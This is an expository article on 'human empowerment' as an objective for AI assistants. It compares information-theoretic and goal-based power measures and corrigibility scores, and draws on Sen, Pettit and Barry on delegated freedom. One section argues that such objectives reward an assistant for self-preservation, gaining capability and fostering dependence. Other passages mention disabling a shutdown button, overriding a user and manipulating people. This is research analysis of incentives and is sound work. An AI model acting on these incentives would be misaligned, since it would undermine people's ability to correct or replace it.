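# Counting control through an AI as human empowerment

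## Rewarding an assistant for a person's power

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI systems that work alongside people. An assistant with this objective acts to widen the range of outcomes that a particular person can bring about, and leaves the choice among them to that person. Researchers in this field use "power" to mean this range. Someone facing an open door has more power than someone facing a locked one, whether or not they want to go through. The underlying measure comes from research on adaptive systems in the mid-2000s. Researchers have since tried it on simulated robots, the shared piloting of a video-game spacecraft, and programming assistants built from large language models.

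### Helping without guessing the goal

In much other work on assistance, the assistant infers a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps with that goal. This inference is unreliable because people act clumsily by the standard of their own aims, may not know what those aims are, and change their minds, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out. An assistant that works hard towards a wrongly inferred goal can do harm. The paper likens the alternative, empowering the person, to raising a child, where a good parent equips the child to make decisions that matter and does not prescribe the best outcome in advance. Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their assistant forms no beliefs about what anyone currently wants and needs only a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal and a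 model of how the world works.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a small grid world. A simulated person tried to walk to a goal square but heavy blocks stood in the way. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. In one set of 100 trials, four blocks hemmed the person in at the centre of the grid. An assistant that inferred the goal succeeded every time when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. Typically, it failed because it was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clue. Another assistant ignored goals and maximised the number of different positions in which the person and the blocks could end up. It succeeded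 every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with about 2.6 when the first assistant had two candidates and one was correct.

The simulated person followed a crude rule and the grid was tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about other settings. The pattern is more informative. Inferring the person's goal works better than rewarding empowerment when the assistant is given a short list of possible goals that includes the right one, but no such list exists in open-ended assistance.

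Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) raise a somewhat different complaint about language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They argue that common training methods encourage coding assistants to finish the job on their own, so a programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to fix the one wrong assumption in it. Their alternative doesn't require guessing the programmer's intention. They use a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in programs people have already written, then train the assistant to supply the longest stretch that stays above a threshold of predictability. The assistant therefore writes the boilerplate and stops roughly where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The sample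 is small, and these results don't directly measure what participants were able to do.

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest case for the objective. It argues that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with nearly any long-term aim. An AI that supplied these would therefore serve people whatever their aims, without needing a detailed model of human values; it "simply needs to empower us". One commenter objected that such an AI would aim for people to accumulate resources and never spend them. The author agreed that the objective favours saving over spending, and suggested adjusting how heavily the AI discounts the future.

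*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a related but more careful claim. If an assistant raises a person's influence over a long enough horizon, the person's average success at their aims cannot fall below a certain level. The proof assumes that the person pursues those aims more or less rationally, that every state of the world is reachable, and that the possible aims are spread evenly over all those states. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because most people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

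### Putting power into bits

A designer who wants to reward an assistant for a person's power needs a numerical measure of that power. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the first one in *Empowerment* (2005). They were looking for a single quantity behind several things that living creatures seem to pursue: sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee, money for a person. They suggested that each of these brings more options. Counting available actions is not an adequate measure of options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

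Their solution was to treat action as a kind of communication. The person's actions are a signal sent into the world, and what the person perceives later is the signal that comes back. Information theory has two standard quantities for such a channel. Mutual information is the average amount of information, in bits, that the received signal contains about the transmitted one, given how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity is the highest value that mutual information can reach when the sender is free to use the signals in any proportions. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from a person's possible actions to the later state of the world they perceive. With A for the action and S for what the person perceives afterwards:

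empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A, where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about what the person will perceive, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's action.

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons and then looks at a lamp. The left button turns the lamp red and the right button turns it green. If the person presses each button half the time, red and green are equally likely beforehand, so H(S) is 1 bit. The button pressed determines the colour, so H(S | A) is 0. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. If both buttons turn the lamp red, the colour doesn't depend on the button and empowerment is 0, even though the person still has two actions. If the buttons are set to red and green but the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

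Under this definition, a person's empowerment depends on what they can perceive and on what they could do, whatever they actually do. Klyubin and colleagues observe that turning a page with the left hand or the right is one action for somebody who attends only to the page, but two for somebody who also feels which hand is moving. Salge and Polani (2017) illustrate the second point with an agent near a cliff that prefers to have the option of jumping but does not jump. Their paper, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposes that robots protect human empowerment, one of three channels in their scheme, instead of obeying verbal rules as in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

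When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can produce and tell apart. It doesn't depend on whether anyone would want those outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where this leads an assistant to choose very badly. The assistant can let a person flip seven inconsequential switches while blocking everything the person might aim for, or it can freeze the switches and let the person reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals about 3.7, so an assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches.

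Heitzig and Potham therefore build their measure on goals. The assistant considers a wide family of possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one if they pursued it. Goal-attainment power is a logarithm of the sum of these estimates, after they are adjusted so that goals the person can't reliably attain count for less. In the simplest case, the person can attain any one of k goals for certain, and their power is log2 k bits. Two goals give 1 bit, and each doubling adds another. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors, Heitzig among them, do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

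### One person, with and without the assistant

Suppose a person has to send a letter and can write it competently in two languages. Their assistant can write it in eight, including the person's two, and uses whichever language the person names. Each language counts as a separate outcome, every attempt succeeds, and the person has no other translator. The person can bring about 2 outcomes (1 bit) by their own skill and 8 outcomes (3 bits) by commanding the assistant. Channel capacity and goal-attainment power give the same figures here because the outcomes are certain, easy to tell apart, and all things the person might want.

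| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | The person's power when the assistant is present and acts as it is expected to act | 8 outcomes, 3 bits |
| Unaided power | The person's power when this assistant is absent and everything else, including other tools and helpers, stays as it is | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |
| Mediated power | Total power minus unaided power, or what the person would lose at once if the assistant disappeared | 3 − 1 = 2 bits |

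A person's unaided power includes what they can do with other people and tools, just without the assistant. If a neighbour would write the letter in two further languages, the person's unaided power is 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, and the assistant mediates only 1 bit. The definition also requires choosing a baseline, which is what the world would look like without the assistant, and this choice is usually harder than the example suggests.

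Each bit represents a doubling, so the same assistant adds different amounts for different people. It adds 2 bits for someone who knows two languages and 3 bits for someone who knows one. A low figure for mediated power can therefore mean that the assistant is weak or that the person already had a lot of power without it.

An example from Du and colleagues shows why the split is useful. A person wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects, and a robot could either move the objects aside or carry the person. If the robot carries the person wherever they ask, both kinds of help may give the person the same total power while the robot is there. But the hallway stays clear after the robot leaves, so clearing it adds to the person's unaided power, while carrying them adds only mediated power, which they lose when the robot leaves. Du and colleagues favour clearing the path, and they say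 the boundary between assisting people and solving tasks for them is not clearly defined.

### The problem as an argument

Advocates of the objective recognize that it would also affect the assistant itself. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* grants that an AI devoted to human empowerment would at first seek power for itself, and that its early efforts would probably be best spent on self-improvement. It also grants that the AI would likely find it easier to do the hard work than to make people better at it. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant with their objective to "protect its own existence and functionality", and they say the objective would need a further modification to give the assistant an incentive to reduce people's dependence on it.

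1. Control through the assistant counts. The objective is total power, so an outcome that the person gets by giving an order counts as fully as one they achieve alone.
2. A more capable assistant gives the person more of this control, because more outcomes are available on command.
3. Control through the assistant ends when the assistant goes. In the example, the person drops from 3 bits to 1.
4. The assistant can foresee how its actions affect its own capability and its own continued operation, has some influence over both, and tends to choose the actions that score best.
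5. So the objective rewards the assistant for becoming more capable and for staying in operation.
6. People who rely on an assistant may lose skills or let other sources of help lapse, and their total power shows no loss while the assistant remains.
7. So the objective may give the assistant no reason to prevent dependence, and perhaps some reason to become indispensable, in the sense that the best available alternative could not make good its loss.

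Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions. The other five are premises, and they differ in kind.

Premise 1 is a matter of definition, because the designer decides what the measure includes. Published measures tend to include the assistant's contribution. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines the person's influence over future states "while interacting with the robot", and Salge and Polani treat the robot as part of the person's surroundings, like a wall or a door. Whether ability that depends on an assistant should count as the person's own power is a philosophical question that the choice of formula can't settle.

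Premise 2 is a factual claim about assistants and the people who command them. Whether it is true depends on whether the assistant understands and obeys the order, and whether the person knows what to ask for. For example, an assistant's ability to write a ninth language adds nothing to the power of someone who doesn't know it has that ability.

Part of premise 3 is true by definition. Mediated power disappears with the assistant because the term means whatever power the person would lose at that moment. The other part, how much of a given person's power is mediated, depends on their circumstances. Someone with a second, equally good assistant at hand would have the same 3 bits of total power but no mediated power.

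Premise 4 is also a factual claim, and it may be true of some systems and not others. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that plans with a model of the world. In one of their cases, that world contains a button that destroys the assistant and a way to disable the button. Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant that can only suggest text, and it learns from existing programs how much to suggest.

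Premise 6 combines a factual claim with arithmetic. The factual claim, about whether people lose skills or neglect other help when they have an assistant, has to be tested by studying people. The arithmetic follows from the definitions. If the person in the example forgets one of their two languages, total power stays at 3 bits, unaided power falls from 1 bit to 0, and mediated power rises from 2 bits to 3.

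## How existing measures count what the assistant does on command

Suppose a second person, a polyglot, can write the letter in all eight languages without help. With the assistant present, the polyglot and the person who knows two languages can each produce the same eight letters, so each has 3 bits of total power. Without the assistant, the polyglot still has 3 bits, but the other person has 1. A designer who wants to reward people's own skill differently from their command of the assistant needs a measure that distinguishes these two people while the assistant is present. Most published measures give them the same score, though they calculate it in different ways.

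### The assistant as part of the surroundings

Salge and Polani treat the robot as part of the person's surroundings, so its responses add to human empowerment. If the person says "Turkish" and a Turkish letter appears, the calculation counts the letter as an effect of the person's action, whether or not a robot produced it.

One of their simulations involves no orders. A laser beam keeps a person from crossing a room, and the robot can stand in the beam without damage. Human empowerment is highest when the robot's body blocks the laser, provided the person is near enough to use the gap. It falls when the robot stands so close to the person that it gets in the way. When the robot is far off, its position doesn't affect human empowerment, so maximizing that alone gives the robot no reason to come back.

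Partly for this reason, Salge and Polani propose three channels and suggest that a robot should maximise a combination of them:

- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to the robot's own sensors. A robot that maximises it avoids breakdowns and tight corners, so it works as a rough drive for self-preservation.
- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to the person's perceptions.
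- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It rewards the robot for staying where the person can affect it.

In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a set distance, so the person can stop it by stepping forward, and transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around them. In another, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever it has a clear view. Here the person's influence depends on the robot's own responses, and the robot can strengthen it by responding the same way every time. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such patterns and use their movements as "proto-gestures", the beginnings of a command language.

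The calculation doesn't require commands that make sense to the person. An assistant that wrote Greek when asked for Turkish, and Turkish when asked for Greek, would still give the person 3 bits of human empowerment, because each order would produce a different letter. So would an assistant that responded to a code of coughs the person had never learned. Channel capacity is the most information a sender could transmit by making the best possible use of the signals, whether or not a real person knows how to do so.

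Transfer empowerment has a different weakness because it measures only the person's effect on the robot's sensors. By the definition alone, an assistant that reliably registers which of eight languages the person names scores 3 bits even if it never writes a letter, while a polyglot who writes alone in another room scores 0. Transfer empowerment therefore measures how responsive the robot is to the person, but captures little of what the person can get done. It can also conflict with robot empowerment. In the simulation with the shutdown distance, the robot begins to lose control over its own position in the same ring where the person gains control over it.

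### The chance of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham build goal-attainment power in two steps. The first is a capability, C, which the assistant computes separately for every possible goal g. A goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained. In a given state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = 0 if s does not satisfy g and nothing more can happen

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] in every other case

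Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes goals count for less the longer they take. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for delay. To compute the average, the assistant needs three policies, or rules for what to do in each situation: how this person would act if they had goal g, how other people act, and how the assistant itself acts. Obedience affects the measure through the third policy.

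The second step combines the capabilities into individual power, I:

I(s) = log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring the probability of success leaves a goal that is certain to be achieved at 1 but cuts a goal with even odds to a quarter, so reliable goals get extra weight in the sum.

In the running example, let the goals be the eight finished letters, each taking one step to produce. With γ = 0.99, a person with the assistant has C = 0.99 for all eight goals, so I = log2(8 × 0.99²), or about 2.97 bits. Without the assistant, C is 0.99 for two goals and 0 for six, so I is about 0.97 bits. The round figures of 3 bits and 1 bit are the limits as γ approaches 1. Mediated power is 2 bits both at γ = 0.99 and in the limit, because the discount cancels.

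The next table leaves out delay and varies what the assistant does. In each case the person can still write in their own two languages, and there is time for only one attempt at each letter.

| The assistant's policy | C for the two languages the person knows | C for the other six | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Writes in whatever language the person names | 1 | 1 | 3 bits |
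| Obeys half the time and otherwise writes nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1.81 bits |
| Always writes in Turkish, which the person doesn't know | 1 | 1 for Turkish, 0 for the rest | 1.58 bits |

All three assistants know eight languages. The person's score depends on how much of that knowledge the assistant would make available to them. The score also depends on the person, because C uses a model of what they would do.

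The polyglot also scores 3 bits, and this tie follows from the axioms behind Heitzig and Potham's formulas. One axiom lets C depend only on how probable each course of events is. Another lets I depend only on how capabilities are spread across the goals, regardless of which goal has which capability. If a person forgets a language and an equally reliable assistant supplies it on request, neither C nor I changes. Heitzig and Potham's optional adjustment for the assistant breaking down would give the two people different scores, because the polyglot loses nothing when the assistant fails.

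The designer can also use the list of goals to distinguish the polyglot from the other person. The list can include "a Turkish letter exists" and, if the model of the world records who wrote what, "a Turkish letter exists that I wrote myself". If it includes both kinds of goal for all eight languages, then with the assistant present the polyglot can attain 16 goals (4 bits) and the other person 10 (about 3.3 bits). The formulas allow this, but the designer has to decide that a person might want to write the letter themselves.

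### Promises that turn words into levers

A command is useful only if the person can give it correctly and expects the assistant to carry it out. Channel capacity doesn't account for these conditions, but Heitzig and Potham's measure does, so it rewards the assistant for making commands usable.

Heitzig and Potham model a person who usually picks the option they want but makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. In their formula, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. This person would pick the right language about 60% of the time from a menu of six and about 51% from a menu of eight. Power is 1.09 bits with six options and 1.08 with eight, so the assistant would do slightly better to offer six languages than eight.

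Slips of the tongue give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In another of their examples, a person wants the assistant to do A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If γ is 0.99 and the assistant obeys the first order it hears, C is 0.89 for each goal. If it asks the person to confirm once, and starts again when the two answers differ, C rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower C because the added delay would outweigh the reduction in errors, so the assistant asks only once before obeying.

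Commitments change what the person expects the assistant to do. Suppose the assistant would write in any language the person named, but the person doubts it. Someone who wants a Turkish letter may then not ask for one, and C for that goal falls even though the assistant would have obeyed. Heitzig and Potham prove that a binding promise to do what the assistant would have done anyway never lowers the person's power. Their proof assumes one perfectly rational person, who thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out and whose goals don't depend on whether it makes promises. The promise doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, so every plan the person had still works equally well. But the person now knows what the assistant will do and can switch to a better plan if there is one. C therefore can't fall for any goal and will usually rise for some.

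An earlier version of the theory creates the same incentive more directly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the assistant models the person as planning for the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. The paper makes this assumption "not for realism" but to encourage commitments, such as labelling buttons properly or promising to react to certain spoken commands in certain ways. In the letter example, if the assistant has promised nothing, the person assumes it might ignore every order. They then have no reason to ask, and if they don't, their power is 1 bit. Once the assistant has committed to writing in the language named, they ask, and their power is 3 bits. In both versions of the theory, C is calculated from what the assistant will really do, and the pessimism affects only the person's plans.

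After such a promise, saying "Turkish" works like pulling a lever. The 2026 paper includes a similar case with buttons. The assistant labels each of k buttons with one of its own policies, the person presses one, and the press binds the assistant to that policy. For any goal, the person presses the button most likely to attain it, so the assistant looks for the set of labels that covers the most goals. With four buttons and one language on each, the best labels are four languages the person can't write, which makes 6 letters possible (2.58 bits). If two of the buttons duplicated the languages the person knows, only 4 letters would be possible (2 bits). The objective therefore leads the assistant to offer what the person can't do alone, although a button works only while the assistant is there to respond.

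### Approximations that people have trained

Both measures are hard to compute outside small worlds. Channel capacity requires a search over every way of acting, and C requires a model of everything that might happen next. The assistants that researchers have trained use substitutes instead, which may not measure what their names suggest.

*AvE* adds an estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to any other reward the assistant has. In the grid world, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment from 1,000 sampled futures. Their count of final positions included those of the blocks, which only the assistant could move, so variety produced by the assistant's own moves counted as the person's empowerment.

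Du and colleagues needed a faster measure for their study with human players. The players steered a spacecraft to a landing site in the video game *Lunar Lander*, while a copilot program could change their inputs. From each state, the software simulated 10 random flights and measured how widely the lander's final positions spread. The player and copilot steer the same craft, and Du and colleagues describe the empowerment of this shared system as "coupled". The spread therefore shows how controllable the lander is but doesn't show who is controlling it. Random buffeting would also widen the spread, so they acknowledge that the method works only if noise is low and about the same everywhere.

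Twenty people practised for 25 rounds and then flew 50 with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the empowerment term and 17% with the one trained without it. Participants' comments suggested that the better copilot generally steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. The reward for human empowerment had led the copilot to take over part of the flying, which helped in moderation. When Du and colleagues weighted this term too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. The researchers report no solo flights after the assisted ones, so the study can't show whether the players themselves became better or worse pilots.

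*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* bases its measure on how a person actually uses their actions instead of the best use they could make of them. This measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's action and a later state, given how the person and the assistant tend to behave, added up over time with later steps counting for less. If the person asks for each of the eight languages equally often, a single choice of language carries 3 bits. If they want the same language nine times in ten and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, it carries about 0.75 bits, although all eight remain available. The polyglot's score drops in the same way. The measure gives no credit for an ability that nobody uses, whether it is a skill or a command.

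The training method shows exactly which of the assistant's actions count. The assistant learns two predictions of the future and receives, at each step, a reward close to

log [ P(future | state, person's action, assistant's action) / P(future | state, assistant's action) ]

The assistant's current action appears in both predictions, so it earns nothing for a result that would have occurred whatever the person did. If it writes a Turkish letter unasked, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. If it waits and writes in the language the person names, learning the person's choice raises the probability of that letter from 1/8 to 1, and the reward is 3 bits. The measure therefore distinguishes help on command from uninvited help, but not from the person's own skill, because the predicted future includes everything the assistant does in response.

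The same preference for following the person appeared in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. The trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It scored 8.4 in that kitchen, compared with 6.0 for an assistant that acted at random. The cook was a program trained to imitate human players, and the experiments involved no real people.

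Ellis and colleagues move further away from measuring what a person can do. Their method for coding assistants uses an inequality: the influence of a programmer's next piece of text on the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about what that text will be. Predictable text therefore has little influence, so the method leaves it to the assistant. The predictability threshold was about 80% in tests with simulated programmers and about 6% in the study with people. However, the inequality doesn't imply that unpredictable text has much influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

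This calculation doesn't refer to commands, and the assistant gets no credit for being able to do more. The tests measured how well the person and the assistant did together, or how much people liked the help. In one set of simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved 17.6% of 554 problems with the new assistant and 7.0% with the best alternative. In the study with 18 people, the 31% rise in acceptance was from 6.18% of suggestions with the baseline to 8.08% with the new assistant. The new assistant interrupted participants less, making about 208 suggestions per person against the baseline's 333. For each suggestion they accepted, participants later deleted an average of 9.6 characters with the new assistant and 12.9 with the baseline.

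Each participant in the study first spent up to 25 minutes on a programming problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. No unaided attempt followed, so the study does not show whether using an assistant changes what people can do without it.

### Influence over the assistant as the thing to measure

Two further measures come from work on corrigibility, which is the property of an AI system that lets people correct or change it. Policy-modification corrigibility applies channel capacity to the system's policy. It is the maximum of

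I(person's policy now; AI system's policy at a chosen later time)

over all the ways of choosing the person's policy. If the person can reprogram an assistant so that it ends up with any one of eight policies, the measure gives 3 bits. The obedient letter writer scores 0, because it has a single fixed policy, "write in the language named", and no order changes that policy. If a settings page let the person fix which language the assistant always used, the score would be 3 bits. Commanding a system and being able to change it are therefore separate kinds of influence, and a system can offer one without the other.

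The score falls if the system disables the means of correction, or if it manipulates people with different aims into installing the same policy. But a high score doesn't guarantee obedience, because a system that always adopted the opposite of the policy the person specified would score just as highly. Each instruction would still lead to a different result. The score also doesn't count any harm that comes with the correction, so a system that killed the person just before adopting the change they had asked for could still score highly.

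The other measure is how much a person's values affect what happens. We draw a set of values at random, let the person act on them, and score the outcome by those values. Then we let the person act on a second set, drawn independently, and score the new outcome by the first set. The person's power is the average of the first score minus the average of the second. The subtraction removes good luck. For example, someone who wants pizza has no power over dinner if everybody in their town gets pizza anyway.

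Suppose the person wants a letter in one of the eight languages, each equally likely, and the outcome scores 1 if they get it and 0 if they don't. With the assistant, they always get it. Acting on someone else's wishes would produce the right letter one time in eight, so their power is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Without the assistant, they get the letter they want two times in eight and otherwise write in a language they know, so their power is 2/8 − 1/8 = 0.125. The polyglot scores 0.875 with or without the assistant. An AI system that maximised this quantity would have reason to turn wishes into results, but the score would not depend on how much of the work the person did. If the system had to infer the person's values from their requests, it might also gain by steering them towards requests that are easy to meet.

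### Which measures can tell a skill from a command

The table compares the polyglot with the person who knows two languages and commands an obedient assistant to use the other six. Both have access to the assistant.

| Measure | What it counts | Can it tell a skill from a command? |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Whatever the person's actions can change in what they later perceive | No. Both people score 3 bits. |
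| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Whatever the person's actions can change in the robot's sensors | Not reliably. Commands reach the sensors, while a skill counts only if the robot perceives its results. |
| Goal-attainment power | The chance of attaining each goal, given what the assistant will do | No. Both score 3 bits, unless doing the thing oneself is among the goals. |
| Spread of final states, as in *AvE* | How varied the possible futures are | No. In the lander it doesn't separate the player's control from the copilot's. |
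| Effective empowerment | How much the person's usual actions reveal about the future | No. It separates commanded help from uninvited help. |
| Predictability of the next text | How easily a language model could guess what the programmer writes next | No. It doesn't estimate what the person can do. |
| Policy-modification corrigibility | How many ways the person can change the assistant's policy | No. Both score 0 if the policy is fixed, because neither skills nor ordinary orders count. |
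| Difference made by the person's values | How much better things go, by those values, when the person acts on them | No. Both score 0.875. |

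## When delegated ability is a person's own power

Most published measures give the polyglot and the person with the assistant the same score. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a person's own power can include results that someone else produces for them. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using doctors, police officers and rich patrons as examples of the helper. They usually write about "freedom" or "capability" instead of power, but they too disagree about which outcomes a person counts as able to bring about.

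### Deciding a result without producing it

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen came to this question through his 1970 theorem. It shows that no rule for combining people's preferences into a consistent social ranking can work for every pattern of preferences, respect unanimity, and leave at least two people "decisive" over something in their personal sphere. Critics then asked what "decisive" means. On a narrow reading, a person is decisive only if their own choice settles the matter. On a broader reading, the result only has to match what they would have chosen, whether or not they get to choose.

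Sen examined the narrow reading in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and defended the broader one in *Liberty and Social Choice* (1983), using the case of an unconscious patient. The doctors know that the patient would refuse a certain treatment, so they withhold it, although they think this lowers the chances of recovery. Sen holds that they serve the patient's liberty well, even though the patient controls nothing. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, quotes Sen's conclusion: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

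In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) distinguishes following a patient's wishes from acting for the patient's well-being. Suppose the patient is a well-known opponent of medicines derived from cruel experiments on animals, and the doctor believes that one of these medicines would work best. A doctor who withholds it respects the patient's freedom, whereas a doctor acting for the patient's well-being would give it. Sen calls the patient's influence over the doctor who withholds it "indirect power" and finds the same power in ordinary dealings with attorneys and loyal friends. Groups can also have it, as when local authorities eliminate an epidemic because the residents want them to.

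Asking an assistant to write a letter is an easy case by this standard, because the person asks for the letter and gets it. An assistant that drafts a reply overnight because the person would want one is closer to the doctor, but Sen's broader reading covers both the letter and the reply.

Some critics objected to judging liberty by outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights let each person fix certain features of the world, and that society chooses only among what remains. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty and that the 1983 defence doesn't rescue it. If liberty consists of permitted actions, a person's liberty over letters is the permission to order one. Sen answers in *The Idea of Justice* with the example of a non-smoker's right not to have smoke blown in her face. This is a right to an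 outcome, and we can tell which rules protect it only by looking at what happens under them. His answer is persuasive at least for a measure of what people can bring about, since permission to order a letter that never arrives doesn't increase what a person can bring about.

### Getting what one wants by luck

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made two objections to Sen. The first, in a 1993 essay, was that Sen's talk of capability and achievement gives an "athletic" picture of well-being, in which only what people achieve by their own activity does them good. But babies benefit from food without exercising any ability to feed themselves, and adults benefit from living where there is no malaria. The second objection, which Cohen pressed further in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), was that Sen counts people as free when the world merely happens to match their wishes. Olsaretti (2005)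 presents the objections as a dilemma in which Sen's approach either defines freedom too broadly or makes well-being too active.

Sen answered the first objection by saying that "athleticism was never intended" and that public action can greatly extend what people are able to do. The example of the unconscious patient supports this, since the patient cannot physically act.

Pettit answers the second, stronger objection by tightening the definition, so that a preference is decisive only if the person gets the result because they prefer it. Sen had written that police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged. Pettit agrees, assuming the police do this because citizens want it and would have to change course if citizens wanted something else. A person's preference can control a helper in several ways. The helper might follow current or old instructions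 or, under threat of dismissal, guess what the person wants. The helper might even serve somebody else with similar wishes, as long as the person accepts this only because it works for them and would otherwise step in.

The political theorist Brian Barry supplied some useful arithmetic in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). Success is the probability that a person gets the result they want if they try for it. Luck is the probability that they get it if they don't try. Decisiveness is the difference:

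decisiveness = success − luck

The subtraction removes good luck, as it does in the measure based on the difference a person's values make. A person who wants a letter in Turkish has a decisiveness of 0 if the assistant writes every letter in Turkish whatever anybody says, and 1 if it waits for an order and obeys.

Goal-attainment power doesn't subtract luck, so the assistant that always writes in Turkish raised the person's score from 1 bit to 1.58. If the designer replaced each goal's chance of success with its decisiveness, that score would fall back to 1 bit, while the score with the obedient assistant would stay at 3 bits.

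The unconscious patient can't try for anything, so Barry's comparison has to vary the patient's preference instead. If the doctors would have given the treatment had they known the patient wanted it, the patient's preference decides the matter. If they would have withheld it anyway, perhaps because the hospital had run out, the patient got what they wanted by luck.

In *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Begon (2015) accepts Cohen's view that freedom requires control but denies that this is a problem. Begon grants that benefits people receive passively may well improve their lives, but argues that public policy should aim at control because a government that improves people's lives without consulting them treats them as unfit to decide. Begon therefore accepts sterilisation when the person chooses it but not when the state imposes it for population control. By the same reasoning, Begon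 would have the affected population vote on eradicating malaria, even though hardly anyone wants the disease.

Begon's "control" is less demanding than the title suggests, because it requires only a decisive preference, which the unconscious patient can have. But Begon adds that the person should form this preference without coercion, knowing the relevant facts, in a clear emotional state and after careful thought. This condition matters for an assistant that talks with the person all day, because the assistant could influence what the person requests and then carry out every request faithfully.

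### A preference that wins whatever it is

Pettit sets two tests for a decisive preference. The first is that it must be decisive whatever its content. Someone with a free choice between A and B gets A if they prefer A, and gets B if they prefer B.

The argument for this test is that if people were free whenever they got what they preferred, a prisoner who wanted to leave could become free by coming to like prison. That can't be right, because the door is still locked. The argument assumes that a change of taste alone can't give a person more freedom. This is hard to deny if power means a range of outcomes, since the prisoner's range hasn't changed. Sen also accepts the test, and notes that standard consumer theory fails it. That theory values a set of options by the best one in it, so removing all the others counts as no loss.

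Sen still wouldn't dismiss the lucky person's position as worthless. In *The Idea of Justice*, a believer whose religious practice happens to be the one the state enforces has no real choice of religion. But they can live as they like, while a neighbour with heterodox beliefs can't, and Sen sees "a freedom of some importance" in that. This advantage is real, but a measure of power can leave it out if something else records how well people's lives go.

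An assistant passes the content test only for requests it will carry out. Suppose an assistant writes in eight languages but refuses to write complaints about the company that made it. The person's preference is then decisive about the language of a letter but not about its subject.

### A preference that needs somebody's goodwill

Pettit's second test is that a preference must be decisive without depending on another's favour. An ability is favour-dependent if it lasts only as long as someone else allows it. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend a fortune on poor subjects. They get food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters, and treatment abroad for serious illness. The ruler doesn't mind if people decline any of this, so their preferences pass the content test. Pettit holds that the subjects still lack the capability to live well, because the ruler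 is free to stop, "however probable it may be" that the gifts will continue.

Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* discusses an example that Pettit, in later work, takes from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora can do nearly anything her society permits a wife to do. Her husband forbids only macaroons, and she hides those in her skirts. But he could forbid other things whenever he liked, so on Pettit's view she isn't free. Pettit calls this view "republican", after a tradition that goes back to Rome and defines freedom as not living under a master.

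The main argument for the second test has the same form as the one about the prisoner. It concerns someone whose masters dislike them and constantly interfere in their life. This person learns to like the masters, to put up with flattering them, or to hide things from them without distaste. The interference stops, and the person's preferences become decisive. If favour-dependence didn't matter to freedom, the person would have become free by self-abasement, which Pettit thinks contradicts our intuitions.

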